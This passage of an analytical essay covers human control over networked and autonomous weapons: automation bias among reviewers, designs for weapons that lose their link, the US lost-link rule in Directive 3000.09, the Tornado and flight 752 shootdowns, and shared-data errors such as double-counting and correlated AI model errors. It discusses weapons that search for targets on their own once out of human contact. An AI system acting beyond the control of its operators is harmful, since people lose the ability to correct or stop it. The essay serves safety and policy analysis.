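On this view, adding people doesn't necessarily add judgement, because each person approves a fragment that someone or something else prepared. In the earlier example, the lawyer and the munitions specialist both relied on the same wrong label for a water tanker. Bode warns that a person at the end of this process may only appear to be in control but still take the blame, a role that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

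Bode suggests that armed forces map where people and machines interact and decide what balance between them is acceptable at each point. Leaving more to machines may be less of a problem when they sort data than when they nominate targets.

Shereshevsky describes how AI could increase destruction even if every review were excellent. He imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so limited capacity has often restrained destruction in practice. A reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful can't replace that restraint. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that armies might cause similar destruction without such systems.

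An experiment could largely settle the disagreement about control. Researchers could plant known errors in a realistic exercise, such as a water tanker labelled as a launcher, and record how many get past nomination, legal review, approval and the chance to abort. They could give some teams only the network's labels and others raw video as well. If supporters are right, later reviewers should catch many of the errors that earlier ones miss, but if Bode is right, most errors that get past the first step should also get past the rest. The experiments described above can't settle the disagreement because they tested one person's response to one recommendation.

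The argument that networks weaken human judgement seems stronger for approving targets than for aborting attacks, where networks seem more likely to help. An officer who approves a target label usually depends on work that other people and software have already done. An operator who aborts an attack may be acting on new video that nobody had when it began, but the ability to abort adds much less without such evidence.

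### Remedies for particular failures

Some reviewers make mistakes because the screen doesn't show how weak the evidence is. A better display for the launcher might show that the drone video supports the label, that radar cannot confirm it and that the last clear photograph is three months old. In *Black Box Warfare*, participants were less reluctant to use the AI when given information about its sources. They therefore approved more of its recommendations, which is useful when the AI is right, but the published abstract doesn't report whether they became better at rejecting bad ones. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Displays should therefore show disagreements between sensors at least as prominently as the reasons in favour of an attack.

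The system could instead show operators information without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots handling ice on their aircraft. Accurate computer advice helped the pilots, but those who received wrong advice did worse than those who received none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays should present information without advice unless the advice is perfectly reliable. That standard is too strict for a ship with seconds to defend itself, but it makes sense for planned strikes.

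Active consent can make reviewers examine targets they would otherwise approve out of habit. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose showing users each step of a decision and requiring them to criticise it and consider alternatives. An operator might have to mark the part of an image that identifies a target as a launcher, then name the civilian object it could most plausibly be instead. This takes time, and people can learn to give the required answers without thinking. Annett and Giordano would make human checkpoints mandatory only above defined levels of escalation, which would reserve the effort for the most dangerous decisions.

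Training alone is unlikely to prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

If several reviewers rely on the same label, at least one of them needs independent information. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch 75% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 50% if both read the same faulty database entry and miss the same errors. The second reviewer should have a different source, such as a recent photograph, and should write down what the object is before seeing the software's label. Working in that order takes very little extra effort, and participants in the aircraft experiments already did so. To counter a triage trap, the reviewer also has to see some of the alternatives that the software discarded.

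Reviewers who rarely see a wrong recommendation can practise on errors planted in exercises. If software is wrong once in 100 proposals, someone who reviews 20 a day will meet about one error a week and may never learn that it was an error. In an exercise, trainers can plant an error in one of every ten proposals and tell participants afterwards which ones they missed. An article in the legal journal Justice recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedures that encourage them to question it, and reports that the IDF follows this approach. Training can also teach people to trust a system too much, as it did with US Patriot missile crews.

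A commander could also use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch the software's mistakes. If they catch only three out of 20, they are removing few of those mistakes, and the commander can require a second source or reduce the number of targets before anyone uses the system in an attack.

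## What happens when the link fails

A reviewer can correct a mistake during an attack only while connected to the weapon. Jamming, a hill, a broken antenna or a software fault can cut that connection, leaving a networked weapon with only its own sensors and the data it has already received. If its software can select a target using those, the weapon has become stand-alone, whether or not anyone planned for that.

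The data link and the command link can fail separately. Suppose an operator is supervising a missile on its way to a mobile launcher. If only the data link fails, the missile gets no updates on the launcher's position, but the operator can still call off the attack. If only the command link fails, the missile may still follow the launcher into a village, and nobody can stop the attack.

A weapon's software can detect a failed link only indirectly, from the absence of messages, so designers have to set a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. A missile with a two-second limit may abandon a sound attack because it passed behind a ridge, while one with a two-minute limit may spend that time acting on data that people have already corrected.

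Losing the link is most dangerous when the operator's only power is to veto an attack, because the weapon then attacks as if the operator had not objected. Designers can prevent this by having the operator's station send a regular signal and letting the weapon attack only while it receives that signal. But an enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the signal.

### Four lost-link behaviours

Designers decide beforehand what a weapon will do when it loses contact, though a commander may be able to change the setting before launch.

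| Behaviour | What the weapon does | Human decision it preserves | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Disarms itself and comes down, if possible away from people | No attack without a working link | The force loses the weapon, and jamming alone can defeat the attack |
| Return | Flies back to a set point | The same, and a person can send it out again | The attack fails, and the weapon needs fuel for the way back and a safe way to land |
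| Continue | Attacks the target that a person last approved | The choice of target, but not the chance to reconsider | The weapon may be wasted if the target has moved |
| Search | Looks for any object that matches its target profile | Only the limits on area, time and type of target | Fewer wasted weapons, but more risk of hitting the force's own troops |

Designers can also combine these behaviours. A drone might circle for a minute in case the link recovers, then continue if the target is a building and abort if the target is a vehicle. This distinction makes sense because a building will still be where the officer saw it, although people may have entered it since.

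Of the ways a drone can respond to a lost link, searching for a new target changes the person's role most. A commander may have agreed to a mission over a town only because a person was going to approve each strike. If the drone starts searching when its link fails, the enemy can end that safeguard by jamming the link. A commander should therefore launch such a weapon only where they would be willing to send it without a link.

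The military case for accepting this risk is that the alternative may be no attack at all. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. In the article's account, a person exercises judgement when deciding to authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. That works fairly well when little can change between launch and impact, as in a short attack on a group of warships far from other shipping. It works much less well over a road that civilians use, because the person's judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

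### How jamming moved decisions onto drones in Ukraine

Pilots fly most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. Defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect, so the link tends to fail close to the target, where the pilot most needs it. Last-mile guidance partly solves this problem by letting software finish the attack once the pilot has marked a target.

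The pilot can choose a target only if it is visible before the jamming starts. When the jammed area is larger, the drone may lose contact before anyone has chosen a target. The force then has to give up the attack, find another kind of link or let software choose. As jamming spreads, the last human decision tends to come earlier and cover more, from "that truck" to "trucks on this road" to "trucks in this area". The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no control antenna, so there was no radio link to jam.

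Jamming doesn't make it inevitable that a force will let software choose targets. Both sides also fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. A force that lets software choose the target is therefore also deciding that range, cost or convenience matters more than keeping a pilot.

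### How old data widen the search

Continuing to an approved target is much harder if the target moves. Suppose the network last reported a vehicle two minutes ago, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), and then the data link failed. The vehicle can have gone 15 × 120 = 1,800 metres in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.8 kilometres:

search area = π × (speed × delay)² = π × 1.8² ≈ 10 square kilometres

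The area grows with the square of the delay, so twice the delay means four times the area.

| Age of the last report | Farthest the vehicle can have gone | Area it may be in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.45 km | 0.6 km² |
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 2.5 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 10 km² |
| 4 minutes | 3.6 km | 41 km² |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 254 km² |

The invented figures from earlier were five look-alikes per square kilometre and a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each. With those figures, a weapon that searches the whole circle has a 23% chance of wrongly accepting a look-alike after one minute and a 64% chance after two.

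The weapon's flight time adds to the delay. If a report is 20 seconds old at launch and the flight takes two minutes, the search area is 14 square kilometres when the weapon arrives. Searching faster won't help much. When the report is two minutes old, the search area is growing by about 10 square kilometres a minute, while a drone that flies at 30 metres per second and sees a strip 500 metres wide covers only 0.9 square kilometres a minute. The longer the drone searches, the more likely it is that a vehicle matching the target is a different one.

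The circle is the largest area the vehicle could be in if the assumed speed is right. A vehicle that stays on one road could be anywhere along 3.6 kilometres of it after two minutes, and doubling the delay only doubles that length. But the driver may speed up, and at 25 metres per second the two-minute circle covers 28 square kilometres.

A commander can use the same formula to decide when a weapon should give up:

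longest delay = √(largest acceptable area ÷ π) ÷ speed

If the commander will accept a search of 1 square kilometre for this vehicle, the last report may be at most 38 seconds old. Designers could build in this limit so that the weapon drops the attack when the time runs out. That would keep the weapon closer to the original decision than a general instruction to continue would. The officer approved an attack on one particular truck, and a camera searching 10 square kilometres may find a different truck of the same type.

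### The lost-communications rule in US Directive 3000.09

The US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, once had a rule for lost links. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required designers to ensure that certain semi-autonomous weapons would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected if communications failed or got worse. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The rule allowed such a weapon to abort, return or continue, but not to search for a new target.

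The rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons on or integrated with uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones. It didn't cover a missile on a crewed aircraft, a ground battery with a crew, or weapons classed as autonomous, which may select their own targets even when the link works.

The rule is missing from the next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The closest provision requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A lost link doesn't by itself trigger this requirement, so a drone is allowed to keep searching alone inside a permitted area if commanders intended it to.

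The deletion may matter less than it seems. Scharre (2023) led the group that drafted the original directive, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* annotates the new text to flag the most significant changes, but it does not mention the deletion. In effect, a weapon that did not meet the 2012 rule needed a review by senior officials, who could still approve it. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon skips the review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need the review under either version. The deletion did remove a clear default for designers.

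The word "intended" is important here. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) states that some weapons that could act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If such a weapon loses its link, its software can still select a target, and only a setting or an earlier order prevents it from doing so.

Another change in 2023 made link failure more important. The old directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from the senior review only if people were with them. As Scharre explains, those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text extends the exemption to networked weapons located away from the base or ship they defend, as long as they target equipment and not people. If the command link to one of them fails, there may be nobody nearby to switch it off.

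Under the directive's definitions, a weapon counts as supervised only if its design lets operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even after a system failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that both versions of the directive list worsening communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a weapon nobody can stop after its link fails isn't supervised and shouldn't get the exemption. This reading is sensible, but the directive doesn't state it outright.

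The 2023 text also excludes mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons. The last two exclusions matter in a network because a surveillance drone's last report may stay on an officer's screen after the drone loses contact and lead to an attack, although the directive doesn't apply to the drone. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover armed drones operated by the CIA, as Human Rights Watch points out.

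The directive's wording may change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the new version cut testing or limited human judgement.

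The memorandum does not mention lost links, but it calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that with a weapon that is out of contact, so this would be a good reason to restore a lost-link rule. But the memorandum also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Tan reported in late July that the update was still pending. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version.

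### Tornado ZG710

The directive's old lost-link rule wouldn't have applied to the Patriot, a crewed American ground-based air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, ZG710, returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), described the battery as operating "autonomously". The word meant that the battery was working without its normal connections to headquarters, and its crew still decided to fire.

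Patriot's computer classifies an object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics, including any lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards its base. The radar screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The IFF system queried it and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence as its rules allowed.

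The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many different anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 real missiles fly towards a battery during a war. The broad profile matches every missile and 5% of the aircraft, and 2% of those aircraft fail to answer the IFF query. Ten aircraft and ten missiles then pass both tests, so half the symbols are wrong. If the profile matches only 0.5% of the aircraft, one aircraft is expected to pass both tests, and ten of the eleven symbols are right. If the enemy fires no such missiles, every symbol is wrong under either profile.

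A crew can't work this out in a minute, and this crew's training didn't prepare it to question the symbol. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

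The battery was short of information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio, through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. It had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The inquiry thought the poor connections might have made those codes harder to get. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working.

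But the Tornado's own IFF also had a fault. Mode 4 worked when ground crew checked it before the flight, yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. If the fault disabled every mode, the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

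### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defence crews were expecting a response, but civilian flights were still leaving the airport.

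Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board stated in its final report, published in March 2021, that the unit's crew had not realigned the radar correctly after a recent move, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing out of the airport therefore looked like an object approaching Tehran from the southwest.

The operator tried to report the object to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. Under the unit's procedures, an operator who received no answer was not allowed to fire. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile about half a minute later. In the days after the shootdown, a Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

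A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence the shootdown was premeditated. It criticised Iran for concentrating on the operator and explaining too little about the decisions of senior officials, who had left the airspace open. The misaligned radar and the failed message are plausible, but public information about them comes mainly from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles.

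### Would a working link have saved either aircraft?

In both cases a person decided to fire, using local radar data and without the wider picture that might have exposed the mistake. Both units were under time pressure and expected an attack. The cases are better evidence about isolated crews than about lost-link software, because neither involved an autonomous weapon picking a target after losing its link.

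A better connection would probably have helped the Patriot crew. The inquiry considered that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. In the invented example, if information from other units cleared nine of the ten aircraft that had passed both tests, the link would reduce false alarms as much as the narrower profile did. But the inquiry listed many other contributing factors, and changing one of several might also have saved the Tornado. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and a different route home might have kept the aircraft away from the battery.

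In the case of flight 752, a working link could have passed on the radar error. If the operator had got through and reported the object's position from his misaligned radar, the coordination centre would have looked in the wrong place. Finding no airliner there, its staff might have taken this as confirmation that the object was hostile. The call would have helped if the staff had ordered him to wait, or had compared his screen with their own information and noticed that it showed no airliner where one had just taken off.

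The two units also had different rules for acting alone. The Patriot crew was allowed to fire in self-defence, while the Iranian operator, by Iran's account, was required to hold fire but fired anyway. If that account is right, the Iranian unit already had a safe rule for losing the link, and following it would have saved the aircraft even with the link down.

Connected crews make such mistakes too. Less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units that were in contact with their headquarters shot down an American F/A-18.

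## How one error spreads through shared data

A working link can give a crew the information that exposes a mistake, but it can also carry wrong data to them. Engineers call it a common-cause error when one fault makes several sensors, weapons or reviewers wrong together. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators in case it lost power. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and caused a tsunami that knocked out 12 of them. The generators offered much less protection than 13 independent backups would have, because one wave could reach nearly all of them. One piece of wrong data can have a similar effect in a weapons network.

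### Five routes

The simplest way for an error to spread is by copying. Suppose an operator on a frigate labels a friendly helicopter as hostile. The data link sends the label to five other ships, whose crews see a hostile symbol without having judged the helicopter themselves. A captain who hears that all six ships show the same symbol may think that six crews each judged the helicopter hostile, when only the frigate's operator did.

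A disagreement between screens could warn crews of an error, but they may not know that their screens disagree. CNA, a US research organisation, has studied the Navy's data links since the 1980s. Its *Navy Interoperability* describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter each show the same jet differently, and none of the officers is aware of the discrepancy. CNA also writes that weapons systems have frequently misidentified friendly aircraft as hostile over the past three decades because the systems failed to work together.

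Software can also attach a correct label to the wrong object. Suppose a friendly aircraft and an enemy drone cross paths, and the software swaps their tracks. The aircraft is then labelled "hostile" and the drone "friend". Engineers can adjust how readily the software treats two tracks as the same object, but no setting removes every error. Navtech Radar's *Track Correlation*, a manufacturer's manual, explains that narrow settings make it harder to match tracks that belong together, while wide settings make the software more likely to join unrelated tracks. CNA's research helped bring about a matching algorithm that is now nearly universal in US and allied weapons systems. Using the same algorithm reduces disagreements between crews, but any flaw in it would be present in nearly all of those systems.

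One report can also look like several. Suppose a scout tells headquarters, a brigade and a drone unit that there is a missile launcher in a barn. The brigade and the drone unit each pass the report on to headquarters, which now has three messages and may treat them as three sightings. Engineers call this "data incest". *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, uses the term for any network that counts the same information more than once.

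Copying can make an old record look new. Suppose a drone films a launcher at noon, and someone enters the sighting in a target database at 3:00. If the database shows only the time of entry, an officer who checks it at 3:05 will think the sighting is five minutes old, though the launcher may have left at 1:00. The same thing can happen with buildings over years, as it apparently did with the school in Minab.

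Finally, one system can treat another's action as evidence. Suppose a ship fires at an unidentified object. Software on a second ship raises the object's threat score because of the launch. The first ship's crew sees the higher score and takes it as confirmation that the object is hostile, although neither ship has learned anything about it. People can make the same inference. Scharre mentions an American F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 because its radar had locked onto his aircraft.

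An enemy can also feed false data into a network on purpose, and these spread by the same routes as honest mistakes.

### One report counted three times

The barn shows how much repetition can distort a judgement. Suppose headquarters initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the barn hides a launcher, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The scout's report is four times as likely if a launcher is there as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the report therefore multiplies the odds by 4:

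1/4 × 4 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1, which is 50%

If headquarters treats the three messages as independent sightings, it multiplies by 4 three times:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1, which is about 94%

| Times the report is counted | Odds of a launcher | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The 94% would have been justified if three scouts had each looked for themselves. On a screen that shows only the result, nobody can tell three independent sightings from one that was repeated. If the commander's rule is to attack at 90%, the attack goes ahead only because a sighting was repeated.

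Repetition also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose a drone's camera then shows only a tractor in the barn, which divides the odds of a launcher by 4. The probability should fall from 50% back to 20%. But headquarters starts from 16 to 1, so it ends up at 4 to 1, still 80% confident that there is a launcher.

Headquarters could avoid all this by noticing that the three messages come from one scout, but such checks are much harder when units exchange estimates already blended from several sources. In such networks, it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor contributed what, according to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024). The problem is worst when data travel in a loop. Ship A sends a position estimate to ship B, which blends it with its own and sends the result back. If A treats that result as new, it counts its own measurement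 twice, and its confidence rises without any new measurement.

### Covariance intersection and its cost

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a reply to this problem in 1997. Their method, covariance intersection, combines estimates safely even if nobody knows how much they have in common. It works with the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. Ordinary fusion assumes that the errors are independent and adds up the inverse variances:

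1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection gives each estimate a share, and the shares add up to one:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂, with w between 0 and 1

The software then normally picks the w that makes the combined uncertainty smallest.

Suppose two ships report the same aircraft's position along a line, each with a typical error of 30 metres. Ordinary fusion gives a combined error of 21 metres, which is right if the ships measured independently but too small if one copied the other. Covariance intersection gives 30 metres whatever the weight w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses a similar example and calls the gap between the two results "the price of not knowing the correlation".

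The drawback is smaller when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose each ship's radar is typically off by 10 metres in distance and 100 metres sideways, and the ships see the aircraft from directions at right angles to each other. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion correctly gives an error of about 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres, still far better than either ship could do alone. Both methods give the same position and differ only in the stated error. Forsling and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which covariance intersection gives twice the variance that independent sources would justify.

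If the sources are independent, this caution throws away useful information, and *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's estimates pessimistic for that reason. Pessimism can be dangerous in air defence because a crew may hold fire against a real missile when the network shows its position as too uncertain. A larger stated error can also make it harder to separate two aircraft flying close together, so protection against double counting may increase the risk of merging their tracks.

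The guarantee of covariance intersection also requires each source's stated error to be at least as large as its real error. Iran reported that the radar of the unit that shot down flight 752 pointed more than 100 degrees in the wrong direction. If the stated error of such a radar were one degree, its data would distort the result of covariance intersection as badly as that of ordinary fusion.

Covariance intersection in this form deals with positions and speeds, but a similar rule can be applied to identities. If headquarters gave each of the three messages about the barn a third of its normal weight, together they would multiply the odds by 4, making the probability 50%. But reports from three independent scouts would also produce only 50%, even though they justify 94%. The rule prevents repeated reports from raising the probability too far, but it also gives headquarters no extra confidence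 when several people who looked for themselves agree.

### How much ten sources are worth

Most sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Two radar crews may use different equipment but the same training manual. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of such sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, a short formula gives that smaller number:

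effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten sources and r = 0.3, the result is 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7.

| Correlation between errors | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
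| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between sources, so at a correlation of 0.3 a thousand sources count as fewer than 3.4 independent ones. Reducing the correlation among ten sources from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore helps far more than adding 90 sources of the same kind.

Correlations this high are common among AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, it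 was wrong about 9% of the time.

Copies of one model are even more likely to make the same errors. In a simulated prediction market, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

These tests used language models on text questions, so the figures don't carry over to software that recognises launchers in drone video, though the general warning probably does. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), which examined image-recognition networks for self-driving cars, concluded that developers cannot assume such networks are independent, even when the networks use different data. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of larger models were more alike.

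### Ten weapons with a 1% chance of error

The same overlap matters when weapons act on the data. Suppose ten weapons each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. The expected number of wrong attacks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, whether their errors are independent or fully shared. But independent errors would usually occur one at a time, while a fully shared error would make all ten weapons attack the wrong object.

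| | Independent errors | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong attacks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

An armed force is nearly ten times as likely to have at least one accident when its ten weapons err independently as when they share an error. But when a shared error occurs, all ten weapons attack the wrong objects at once. That could destroy a friendly unit or start a war, whereas ten separate mistakes over several years may each kill a few people. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a disaster without an estimate of how much the errors overlap.

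Linked weapons have an advantage once someone notices the mistake, because one correction can reach them all. Suppose the ten weapons share a wrong label and strike ten minutes apart. An observer sees what the first one hit, and staff correct the label across the network 15 minutes after that strike. Two weapons have struck by then, and the correction stops the other eight. The expected number of wrong attacks falls from 0.1 to 0.02, much lower than with independent errors, where correcting one weapon does nothing for the others. If the weapons strike one minute apart, however, all ten have struck before the correction arrives.

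Weapons with no data link can still fail together if they run the same software. Suppose ten stand-alone drones carry identical software that mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a rocket launcher, and a commander sends them to ten valleys after the first snowfall. They may all make the same mistake that morning, and nobody can reach them with a correction. Scharre reports a similar failure in crewed aircraft. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers of eight aircraft shut down when they crossed the international date line, which testers had not tried.

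Varying the software helps only partly. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on cooperative tasks, including the card game Hanabi, and found that copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Most of the overlap came from cases that were hard for every model, and mixing different models did not remove that part. Snow on a tractor could be such a case for any software that relies on cameras.

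Scharre considers people safer in this respect because, although they make mistakes too, thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way. This argument is good when people look at the object themselves, but much weaker when a hundred reviewers all read the same label.

### Normal accidents and runaway interaction

Some of these failures are hard to foresee because no single part has to fail badly. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent them. Complex means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled means that a failure reaches the next part before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system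 is built, even if they are rare.

Scharre's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In his account, a leaking seal let moisture into unrelated equipment, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

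In a weapons network, a new matching rule on one ship may interact with an old database on another, and an automatic weapon may fire before either crew notices. Scharre therefore measures risk by the damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it. That depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and rate of fire, and on how many weapons of the same type are in use. He adds that very low error rates can give false comfort, since a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft would mean about 200 such attacks over two million encounters.

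One of Scharre's images is the runaway gun. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion article in Common Dreams, explains this as a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. A runaway interaction is harder to stop because it involves several systems that may each work as designed. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Researchers and other officials have since disputed that account, but most agree that automated trading made the fall worse. In effect, the programs treated each other's sales as information about the market, much as the second ship treated the first ship's launch as information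 about the object.

Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share if its price moves too quickly. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warns that battlefields have no such protection and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash. The comparison is useful but somewhat exaggerated, because trading programs can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas weapons take time to reach their targets and run out of ammunition. The danger is greatest where opposing automatic defences or swarms face each other at close range, and much smaller where a person must approve every attack.

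### The objection from high-reliability organisations

Critics of Perrow's theory point to organisations that have run complex and dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines as examples. Researchers credit this safety record to a culture that defers to expertise and learns from failures, and to a structure in which authority can move up or down as the situation demands. *Machine Failing* also reports that some scholars have proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons.

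In testimony quoted by Scharre, an admiral told Congress in 2003 that the US Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that checks submarines' design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy lost only one submarine in the next 40 years, and it had no SUBSAFE certificate.

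Scharre doubts that armed forces could repeat this with autonomous weapons. The submarine service is a small, specialised community, other parts of the US military don't work the same way, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He adds that even nuclear weapons have not always received such care. In 2007 a US bomber carried six of them across the country without its crew knowing.

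The submarine record weakens the fatalistic reading of Perrow. His claim that an accident will happen eventually is almost impossible to disprove, and it matters a great deal whether "eventually" means three years or forty. But SUBSAFE covers hulls and pipes, which engineers can inspect before a submarine dives. A shared target database changes every day and takes entries from many organisations, so no inspection before the mission can cover it. *Machine Failing* also finds that both theories are too limited in scope when applied to military software, and itself examines how armed forces buy and develop that software. This criticism is fair, because if a database can't record when somebody last checked a building, even a careful crew can't make up for that on the day of an attack.

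### Safeguards for shared data

A source label records who or what made the original report. If the messages about the barn carried such labels, headquarters would see that all three came from the same scout, and the probability would drop from 94% to 50%. Complete labels are impractical for positions, which software may blend many times a minute, so covariance intersection is the better tool for those. Identities change less often, and a note that the frigate's operator judged the helicopter hostile at 14:05, from its speed and heading, takes up very little data. Since a hurried crew won't open a list, the screen should show the number of independent sources beside the symbol. If six ships displayed the same hostile symbol with a "1" beside it, a captain would know to ask about the single source behind it.

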